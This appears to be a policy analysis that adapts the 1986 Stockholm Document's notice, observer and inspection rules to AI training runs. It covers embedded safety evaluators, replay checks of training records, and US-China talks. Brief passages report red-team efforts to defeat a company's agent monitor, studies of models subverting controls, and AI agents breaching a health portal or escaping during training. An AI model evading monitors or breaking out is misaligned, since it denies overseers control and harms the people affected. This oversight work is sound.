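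The first inspection took place near Minsk. The Soviet Union had declared an exercise there at 15,000 troops, enough to require notice but 2,000 below the threshold for observers. American intelligence suspected that the exercise was larger because it included parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division. The Los Angeles Times dates the inspection to the end of September 1987, but it also places Minsk in the western Ukraine instead of Byelorussia, now Belarus, so the date may be unreliable too.

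Four US Army officers flew in from Frankfurt, picking up a Soviet navigator on the way. They spent two days travelling by jeep and helicopter over about 20 square miles. They entered no headquarters or command posts but saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no larger than declared. The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey.

By late April 1988, Stewart told Parliament, there had been nine inspections. The Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany had inspected one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. None found evidence of a violation. Everyone may have been keeping the rules, but governments may also have used their first inspections partly to find out whether the other side would let them in. Four officers can judge whether a force reported as 15,000 troops in one area is really 25,000, but they could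 not have settled the later argument over Zapad-2017, which was partly about whether several exercises were really one.

### What a visitor to a training run could see

Observers can see soldiers in a field, but in a data centre they would see rows of cabinets that look much the same whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Observers of a training run would therefore depend on screens and documents, nearly all of which the host would prepare.

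The host could still show them a good deal without giving away the model. The table below is an illustration.

| What observers want to confirm | What the host could show | What would stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| The run is as large as the notice said | Computation used so far and the site's power records | The code |
| It has reached the phase the notice said | A dated list of checkpoints | The checkpoints themselves |
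| The model's abilities are not alarming | Scores on agreed tests, which company staff run while observers watch | The model's answers to dangerous questions |
| The company has the model under control | Limits on its internet access, monitoring systems and a log of incidents | Details that would help an intruder |
| The data includes no biological sequences | A summary of the kinds of data | The data itself |

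A model's parameters, or weights, need the most protection because anyone who copies them has the model. An observer who looked inside a Soviet tank in 1987 did not acquire the division's military strength. Code and data are nearly as sensitive, since they would help a rival train a similar model.

Observers in 1986 were meant to confirm that an activity matched its notice and was not threatening. For a training run, the first would be easier to confirm. If Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, has declared 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training over 75 days, its records should show about half of that after five and a half weeks. Judging whether the model is threatening would be much harder. A test score halfway through pre-training is a poor guide to what the model will do after post-training, and the owner may not choose the most worrying use until a year later.

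Observers could bring their own tests, much as officers in 1987 brought their own binoculars, subject to the host's approval. The company would have less chance to prepare the model for particular questions. But a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon is sensitive, so the two governments might not want to show each other their best questions.

If governments kept the 1986 ratio between thresholds, almost all announced training runs would be open to observers. The Stockholm Document required notice of exercises at 13,000 troops and opened them to observers at 17,000, so if runs required notice at 10^26 FLOP, they would be open to observers at 1.3 × 10^26. All seven runs in the invented calendar for 2027 would qualify, if the biological run had its own lower threshold, as landings did. In 1987, only about a third of the announced exercises qualified. An observer threshold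 of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would open four of the seven runs, counting Larkfield's at its enlarged size.

The rule on timing would also need changing. The Stockholm Document required a host to let observers watch from the time an exercise reached the threshold until it fell below the threshold for the last time. A run's total only rises, so read literally, the rule would let observers arrive at Larkfield's site on about the 38th day and stay indefinitely. Two short visits, one during pre-training and one near the end of post-training, would be more useful and easier to arrange.

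### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to stronger assessment by outsiders, including evaluators who would work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match it. Both promises go further than a guided tour. The evaluators are the nearest thing in practice to observers at a training run, though they would be independent specialists instead of foreign officers and would report on safety instead of compliance with a notice.

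One argument for observers is that they can be present before a model is finished. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. A government that sent observers only to the end of a run could also miss problems that arose earlier.

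Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

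Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Its example of the commercially sensitive kind is "compute or training information", and the amount of computation is the central figure in a notice. Anthropic is willing to show such information to chosen outsiders under an agreement, but sending it to a rival government would go further.

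OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own post-training tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

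METR's task comes closest to observing a run. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks and the records of the company's monitors. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

Apollo Research and OpenAI have agreed the most detailed public terms for observers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, study whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,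 Apollo can say so.

| | Observers under the 1986 rules | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the visitors | The visiting state | The company | The company |
| Number | Up to two from each state | Six | Six |
| What they see | Units and briefings that the host arranges | Internal systems, roughly as the company's risk assessors do | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
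| What they can publish | Whatever their government likes | Findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

Whether this meets the September pledges is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that access limited to particular tasks falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement both companies signed that autumn. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the pledge, though its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

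Most of the results published so far come from an older kind of work. METR lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it has reviewed such reports since October 2025. In another project, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to defeat the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses that a two-day tour would evidently have missed.

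For a rival government, the main defect is that the company picks the evaluators. NDTV's report mentions experts who worry about the evaluators' independence for this reason. In 1987 a Warsaw Pact general could send his own colonels instead of relying on a NATO consultant. An official in Beijing could not send his own inspectors and would have to decide whether to trust METR, however careful its work. Governments could partly solve this by agreeing on a list of evaluators. They could also ask those evaluators to check whether the run's total computation falls within the range in the notice, a check that no published assignment currently includes.

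### Checking a declared run

The question at Minsk was whether an announced exercise was as small as the Soviet Union had claimed. The right of inspection also covered suspected exercises that nobody had announced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction for computing, between checking that declared uses of chips are what the developer says they are and making sure that there are no large undeclared uses. The paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it applies to the runs discussed here.

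A developer's records of a declared run can be tested by repeating small parts of the work. In rough outline, the method goes like this:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the code and the data it used between them.
2. It sends the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record. Any later change to a record would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer can't rewrite its history after it learns what they want to check.
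3. The inspectors pick a few moments in the run at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from each chosen moment and repeats the next bit of training with the recorded data.
5. It compares the result with what the developer recorded. If they agree, the recorded work does lead to the recorded model.

The inspectors never need to see the parameters, the code or the data. The trusted computer could report only whether each sample matched.

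Random sampling is much better at finding large falsehoods than small ones. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 28 samples, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified a tenth of its records, but only about a 25% chance if it had falsified a hundredth. Small falsehoods matter less for a notice, because the total it gives is approximate.

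Larkfield's run used 100,000 chips, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 100 minutes to repeat one minute of it. In 48 hours it could repeat 28 of the 108,000 minutes of pre-training, which is where the figure of 28 samples comes from. This assumes that the trusted cluster is already on site and working when the inspectors arrive.

No such cluster exists yet for this purpose. Baker and colleagues list building them among the unsolved problems, along with tests that would detect data or code designed to fool inspectors who repeat a run. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them slightly differently, so even an honest developer's run may not give identical results when repeated unless the developer has set up its software for exact repetition. Inspectors would have to accept small differences but not large ones.

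The trusted computer could also check the contents of a notice. It could search the training data for biological sequences, or run agreed tests on a checkpoint and release only the scores. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from checking how the developer produced the model. Genuine records can describe a dangerous model, and a harmless-looking score is little evidence about the model in the notice if it came from a different one.

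### Looking for undeclared runs

Even a perfect check of Larkfield's records would not show what else the company did with its chips. In the second phase of its run, half the cluster is free for other work. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors estimate how much computation a site performed and subtract everything the developer has declared and shown to be true. A large remainder would need an explanation.

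The estimate has to be fairly exact for this to work. Suppose inspectors can establish from power records only that the chips averaged between 40% and 50% of their top speed during the 75 days of pre-training. The difference is about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the compute of a run that would need its own notice. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better estimates of how hard a cluster can work and how much power it draws in doing so.

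The paper describes three technical ways of collecting the evidence. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do, devices on the network cables could record the data that passes between chips, and separate sensors could measure things such as power use. The logs would leave the smallest margin of error, but governments might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. Sensors and some network devices could be added to existing hardware. According to the paper, all three methods could probably be circumvented until there has been substantial progress.

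Methods that rely on people could be ready sooner. Many employees know about a large training run, and some might report a violation if a protected channel existed. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies would continue their current work. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined government, since that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. METR has asked AI developers for private interviews with staff for safety rather than arms control, but the practical arrangements would be much the same.

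Inspectors must first find a site that no government has declared. The Stockholm Document recognised that "national technical means", mainly satellites, could play a role in checking compliance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. A site just below that size holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and, at 40% of top speed, would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Satellites are therefore reasonably good protection against a single hidden site doing a run that required notice. They are much weaker against several smaller sites working together, and nearly useless for a lower threshold such as the 10^23 FLOP one for biological models, which the same site could reach in about seven hours.

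Even for large sites, satellites mostly help inspectors decide where to ask for a visit, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other methods. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will choose whichever route inspectors are least likely to detect. A regime that kept excellent records of declared runs but had no means of finding undeclared sites would mainly check developers who already intended to comply.

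### Two days in a data centre

Suppose China suspects an unannounced run is under way at an American site, and four Chinese inspectors arrive 36 hours after it requests an inspection. Their ability to establish the facts would depend mostly on what the two governments had installed beforehand.

| Question | With no preparation | With locked records, sensors and a trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the site? | Yes, roughly | Yes |
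| Are the chips busy today? | Yes | Yes |
| What did they compute last month? | Only what the company's own logs claim | Probably, for large uses |
| Does a declared total look right? | Only a rough check against power bills | Yes, within a margin |
| Is the model dangerous? | No | Only as far as agreed tests reveal |
| Is there a run at another site? | No | No |

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers if each server holds eight chips. Four inspectors, each counting one server a minute without sleep, would get through 11,520 in 48 hours. In practice they would count a sample and check the total against the power supply.

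The 36 hours a state has to admit inspectors are a bigger problem than the 48-hour limit on their stay. A division in the field can't disappear in a day and a half, and if it left, there would be tracks and many witnesses. But an operator can stop a training job in seconds, and the chips look the same afterwards. The inspectors at Minsk could still see the forces they had come to check. For a training run, someone has to collect evidence continuously, starting before anyone has a reason to be suspicious. Faster entry would help a little, but no realistic deadline would be short enough.

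Limits on what inspectors can see also matter more for AI training than they did for military exercises. In 1986 inspectors had no right to look inside military vehicles, which hardly mattered because they could count tanks from outside. Servers are just as easy to count, but inspectors usually need to know what the servers are doing. If a company could declare its software and records a sensitive point, an inspection would confirm little more than satellite images had already shown. If it could not, inspectors might leave with the company's secrets. The trusted computer is meant to avoid that choice, but Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could itself leak sensitive information or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

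An inspection without any of this equipment would still have some uses. Inspectors could confirm that a supposed AI data centre was a cryptocurrency mine, or that a half-built site had no chips in it yet. They could interview staff and compare the answers. A refusal would also be informative, because under a rule like the one in the 1986 document it would itself be a violation.

The inspection quota would need to change if only two governments took part. The limit of one inspection a year from the same state mattered little to NATO, because three of its members could each send a team to the Soviet Union. Under the same limit, the United States and China could each inspect the other only once a year, and each would probably save that inspection for a serious crisis rather than use it on a modest doubt like the one about Minsk. Allowing each side three inspections a year would be closer to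 what the two alliances had in 1987.

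## Who would declare, for which territory, and to whom

In 1986 a defence ministry that announced an exercise knew the date and the number of troops because its own generals had chosen them. Companies choose the dates and sizes of most large training runs, so a government that promised to announce these runs would first have to find out about them.

A government would also have to answer for training runs it failed to learn about. If an American company started a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP without telling anybody, the US government would break its promise to China without knowing it. Chinese officials who noticed the run could not tell whether the US government had not known about it or had lied.

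### What companies already have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the revoked federal order. A company comes under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past that size, but it doesn't have to disclose the run while it is under way unless a serious safety incident occurs. It must report any such incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and it must publish a report on the model when it releases it. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish their general procedures for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

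New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It focuses on safety procedures and incidents, not planned training runs. Neither state conducts foreign policy, so the federal government would have to collect the information for a notice itself.

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report planned training to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and a president could try to use the Act to restore the requirement. The White House accord that several companies signed in September 2026 can't replace that requirement because it is voluntary.

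The European Commission has stronger powers. Companies must notify it around the time they start a large training run. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. These powers cover only models meant for the European market. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so it could not simply forward what it receives to the US or Chinese government.

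Chinese rules concentrate on services for the public. Under interim measures from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. They don't require companies to report a training run in advance, though officials can probably learn a good deal informally, since the state owns the electricity grid and many data-centre operators.

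| Rule | What officials receive | When, relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety procedures, a report on each released model, incidents | Mostly afterwards |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety procedures and incidents | Mostly afterwards |
| EU | Estimated FLOP above 10^25 | At about the start |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services | Afterwards |

The same gap affects accident reports. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on what to tell each other. Advance notice of training runs also requires domestic reporting rules first, then an agreement on what countries will share.

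A short domestic rule could require a company to send its own government the form 56 days before a run, which would give officials two weeks to check it before the 42-day deadline. Larkfield, the invented company whose run starts on 1 March 2027, would have to send the form to Washington by 4 January. The American government could then keep its promise to Beijing, because it could penalise a company that did not send the form.

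### The host announces

Under paragraph 30 of the CSCE's Stockholm Document, the state on whose territory an exercise was planned had to announce it, even if none of its own soldiers took part or their number was below the notification threshold. Any other participating state whose involvement reached the threshold also had to announce it.

This suited West Germany, where NATO held its largest exercises with American, British and Dutch troops. A foreign division needs roads, railways and training areas, so it can't move through a country without that country's government knowing. But a government with a data centre on its territory may know only that a foreign company has rented it.

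#### An American run in a Gulf state

Suppose Harrow Point, the fictional American developer from the calendar for 2027, rents 200,000 H100s from a state-owned company in a Gulf monarchy for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would take about 72 days at 40% of the chips' top speed. If both countries have joined the agreement, both must give notice, the Gulf state because it is the host and the United States because its company is doing the whole run.

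Neither government could fill in the form alone. The Gulf government knows the site's location, its power supply and how many chips came through customs, and it can read the rental contract because it owns the landlord. It doesn't know the model's purpose or training data, and it could calculate only an upper limit on the total FLOP, from the number of chips and the length of the lease. Harrow Point could give Washington the rest, but only if American law covered the company's runs abroad. A law that applied only to data centres in the United States would not cover this run.

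Two notices for one run are useful because a rival can compare them. If the Gulf state reports a five-month lease and Washington reports a 72-day run, Chinese officials can ask what the chips will do for the other eleven weeks. Both notices would need to use the same name for the run, or a reader might count it twice.

Only the United States should have to list the run in an annual calendar. The Gulf state would only have to give the 42-day notice. SIPRI took a similar view in the dispute over the military exercise Certain Challenge, holding that the United States, not its West German host, had to provide the forecast.

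Paragraph 40 let a host delegate some of its duties to another state taking part in the exercise, as long as the host specified in its invitation to observers who would do what. A Gulf government would probably delegate most of an observers' visit this way, because it has no access to Harrow Point's training records.

The host's duty matters most when the developer's own government gives no notice. If a Chinese company rented a cluster in Malaysia and Beijing did not declare the training run, Malaysia's notice would be the only one. Malaysia may soon have some of the information it would need. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors.

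#### One run in two countries

Suppose Larkfield trains one model at two sites, with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in Ohio and 7 × 10^25 in Ontario. The total of 1.6 × 10^26 exceeds the notice threshold, but neither site reaches it alone. If each government counted only the computation on its own territory, neither would announce the run.

The 1986 wording avoids this problem because its threshold applied to the whole exercise, not the part in each country. Canada would therefore announce the run as a host, even though its share is small and the company is foreign. Both notices should give the full total and the share at each site. If a power shortage in Ohio later forced Larkfield to move work to Ontario, only the shares would change, and a short correction would be enough.

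Canada would have to take the total from Larkfield on trust. It could check the Canadian share against the site's electricity use, but for the rest it would depend on what Washington could establish. A rival that doubted the figures would have to request an inspection in each country, because a state can admit inspectors only to its own territory. Paragraph 75 helps a little, because it opened foreign forces inside an inspected area to inspection along with the host's. By analogy, Canada could not refuse on the ground that the chips in Ontario were running work for an American company.

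#### Deciding which country a company belongs to

Soldiers serve one state, but an AI developer may have its headquarters in one country, its owners in a second and its chips in a third. An American export rule from mid-November 2026 contains a usable test. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips remotely in third countries (BIS 2026).

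According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world requires a licence if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. A notice rule would have to do the same for linked data centres in Ohio and Ontario.

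The amount is far below what a notifiable run would use. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates it with about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about four days to reach the lower 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models.

### Which territory counts

Annex I of the Stockholm Document applied the rules to the whole of Europe and the adjoining sea and air space. Activities at sea or in the air counted only if they affected security in Europe and were part of an activity taking place there. The United States and Canada were full participants, but the rules covered none of their territory. The United States could train a division in Texas without telling anyone and had to give notice only if the division went to Europe. Soviet territory east of the Urals was also excluded, but the rules did cover the part of the Soviet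 Union where most of its people lived.

The difference had a military reason. Governments feared a surprise attack in Europe, and a division in Texas was weeks away from being able to launch one. If it crossed the Atlantic in large enough numbers, the rule on arriving forces required notice.

A developer can copy a finished model to another continent in hours, so a training run in Texas and one in Inner Mongolia concern a rival equally. If the zone left out some countries, developers could move their largest runs there to avoid giving notice, just as they already choose sites for cheap power and quick permits.

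A zone limited to the United States and China would still cover many of these runs if governments kept the second half of paragraph 30 and applied it to companies anywhere in the world.

| | Site in a participating state | Site elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer from a participating state | Both the host and the developer's government announce | The developer's government announces |
| Developer from another country | The host announces | Nobody announces |

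The 1986 rules left the right-hand column empty, because a participating state did not have to announce what its army did outside the zone. Under the wider version, only a run by an outside developer at an outside site would go unannounced. But a run in the upper right-hand corner would be hard to check, because nobody would have a right to inspect it. A government might also know less about its companies' work abroad than at home.

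The United States and China would have to join first, since an agreement without either one would leave out most of the runs that governments worry about. After them, the most useful members would be countries with large data centres that foreign companies rent. Washington's November rule gives a partial list, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials think the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States, subject to reports by the exporter. The Gulf states would belong on the list for the same reason as in the Harrow Point example.

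Countries that host rented computers may not want to join. Announcing a customer's plans to a foreign government is bad for a rental business, and customers would move to a neighbour that did not join. The host countries of 1986, by contrast, did not compete to attract military exercises.

#### Runs on restricted chips

The November rule also gives China a strong reason not to announce some of its runs. If Beijing gave notice that a Chinese company would train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, American officials could use the notice to find the data centre and cut off its supply of chips. China could omit those runs, but it would then be breaking the agreement from the start.

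Leaving the type of chip off the form and stating only the combined speed wouldn't help much, because the notice would still name the site. The United States could promise not to use notices for enforcement, but Congress would be likely to attack that promise. It would be simpler to begin with runs on each side's own soil and add foreign sites later, though the zone would be uneven in the meantime.

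The rule's long-term effect is uncertain. If it works, Chinese developers will do more of their training at home, where a Chinese notice would cover it. If it drives them to rent computing power through intermediaries, it will be harder to tell who is training what. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions the rule's legal basis. The bureau used to advise that selling computing power as a service was outside its regulations, and it had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

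### Who receives the notices

Under the 1986 document, every state sent its notices to all the others, including Monaco, San Marino and the Holy See, which had no army capable of holding a notifiable exercise. Requests for inspections, the replies and the inspectors' reports also went to everyone. This let small neutral countries learn about exercises near their borders from the states planning them, and let 34 other governments see whether a superpower was following the rules.

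The same approach would harm AI developers commercially. Sending Larkfield's form to 34 governments would come close to publishing it, and the developers' rivals would soon learn the dates.

Sending notices to only one rival government would limit how many governments have the information, and it fits the existing talks. But China would then know more about coming American runs than Britain or Japan would. Countries that an accident might affect would also be left out. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not party to the American and Chinese arrangements, so under a bilateral rule it would have had no advance notice of the system's training.

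The third possibility is a neutral body, like the central agency in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It could keep the full forms confidential and publish only the country, quarter and size range of each run. If a government became suspicious of a run, the body could check it against the form and report whether they matched. This protects companies best, but both rivals would have to trust the same staff with secrets that spies on both sides would want. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A new international agency is therefore unlikely soon.

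The most workable arrangement seems to be for the two main rivals to exchange the full form and send all other participants a shorter notice with the country, the starting month and a size range. The others would also need a right to ask questions. Paragraph 98 of the 1986 text gave every state a right to timely clarification from any other, and let states share the answers with all participants.

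### A promise or a treaty

The Stockholm Document was politically binding, so no parliament had to ratify it, and it took effect little more than three months after the delegates adopted it. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. That can take years, and a FLOP threshold would be out of date by then. Each amendment to update the threshold would bring the same delay.

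Treaties are harder to abandon than political promises, at least on paper. A president ended the American reporting requirement of 2023 with one signature on his first day in office, and a political promise to Beijing could end the same way. However, the Soviet Union kept most of its 1986 promises without being legally bound to, because other governments were watching and it wanted things from them.

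The more important difference from 1986 is that a government can make its own army report without a new law, but a private company can refuse unless the law requires it to. A politically binding agreement about training runs would therefore need legally binding domestic rules, and a treaty probably would too. American and Chinese legislators could pass those rules before any agreement, and each government would benefit even if the talks failed, because it would know what its own companies were planning.

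### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have discussed AI before, with little progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year both presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings notes that this was not a formal agreement. The exchanges Brookings recommends would be just as informal, but might include a promise by the two governments to contact each other about urgent developments.

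Interest revived in May 2026, when officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had prompted discussions about an emergency channel. In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

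InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. The Stockholm Document took more than a hundred numbered paragraphs to settle comparable questions.

Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both would be reported after they happened, whereas notice of a training run would describe a plan. The channel could carry either kind of message, and the technical staff that Triolo thinks it would need could also read training notices.

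#### The November summit

Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be their first exchange about unreleased models, but it would cover testing methods, not the companies' schedules.

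Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. According to EconoTimes's summary, the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's call for coordination on AI risks but no specific mechanism. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports more promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions notice of training runs.

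#### Doubts on both sides

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. In his view, the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives neither country much reason to be open. Even so, VOA reports that he told a panel at the Council that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. In May, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The September agreement shows that this had changed, at least in the White House, though Bessent still describes Chinese models as dangerous and an American lead as the best defence against them.

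Chinese doubts start from the export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. This is an American's account, but events gave it some support. Morrison Foerster dates the start of the remote-access rule to 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says the United States must take concrete steps to address the problems it has introduced. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should describe its computing plans to the country trying to limit its computing power.

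Each side could also think that notices favour the other. A Chinese notice would help Washington judge whether its controls were working. An American notice would show Beijing how far it had to go to catch up, which gives American sceptics a reason to refuse. When one side is ahead, the same form doesn't give both sides equally useful information, so negotiators might have to trade something else, such as a clearer process for chip licences, to make the exchange acceptable.

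The governments could take a smaller step within what they have already announced. If an agent breaks out during training and a government uses the incident channel, its message could include whether the training run is still going, how large it is and when the company expects to resume it. Those are three of the entries in a notice, and a government would be sending them to its rival for the first time because something had gone wrong. The governments may soon have a chance to agree on what such a message contains, since Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times.
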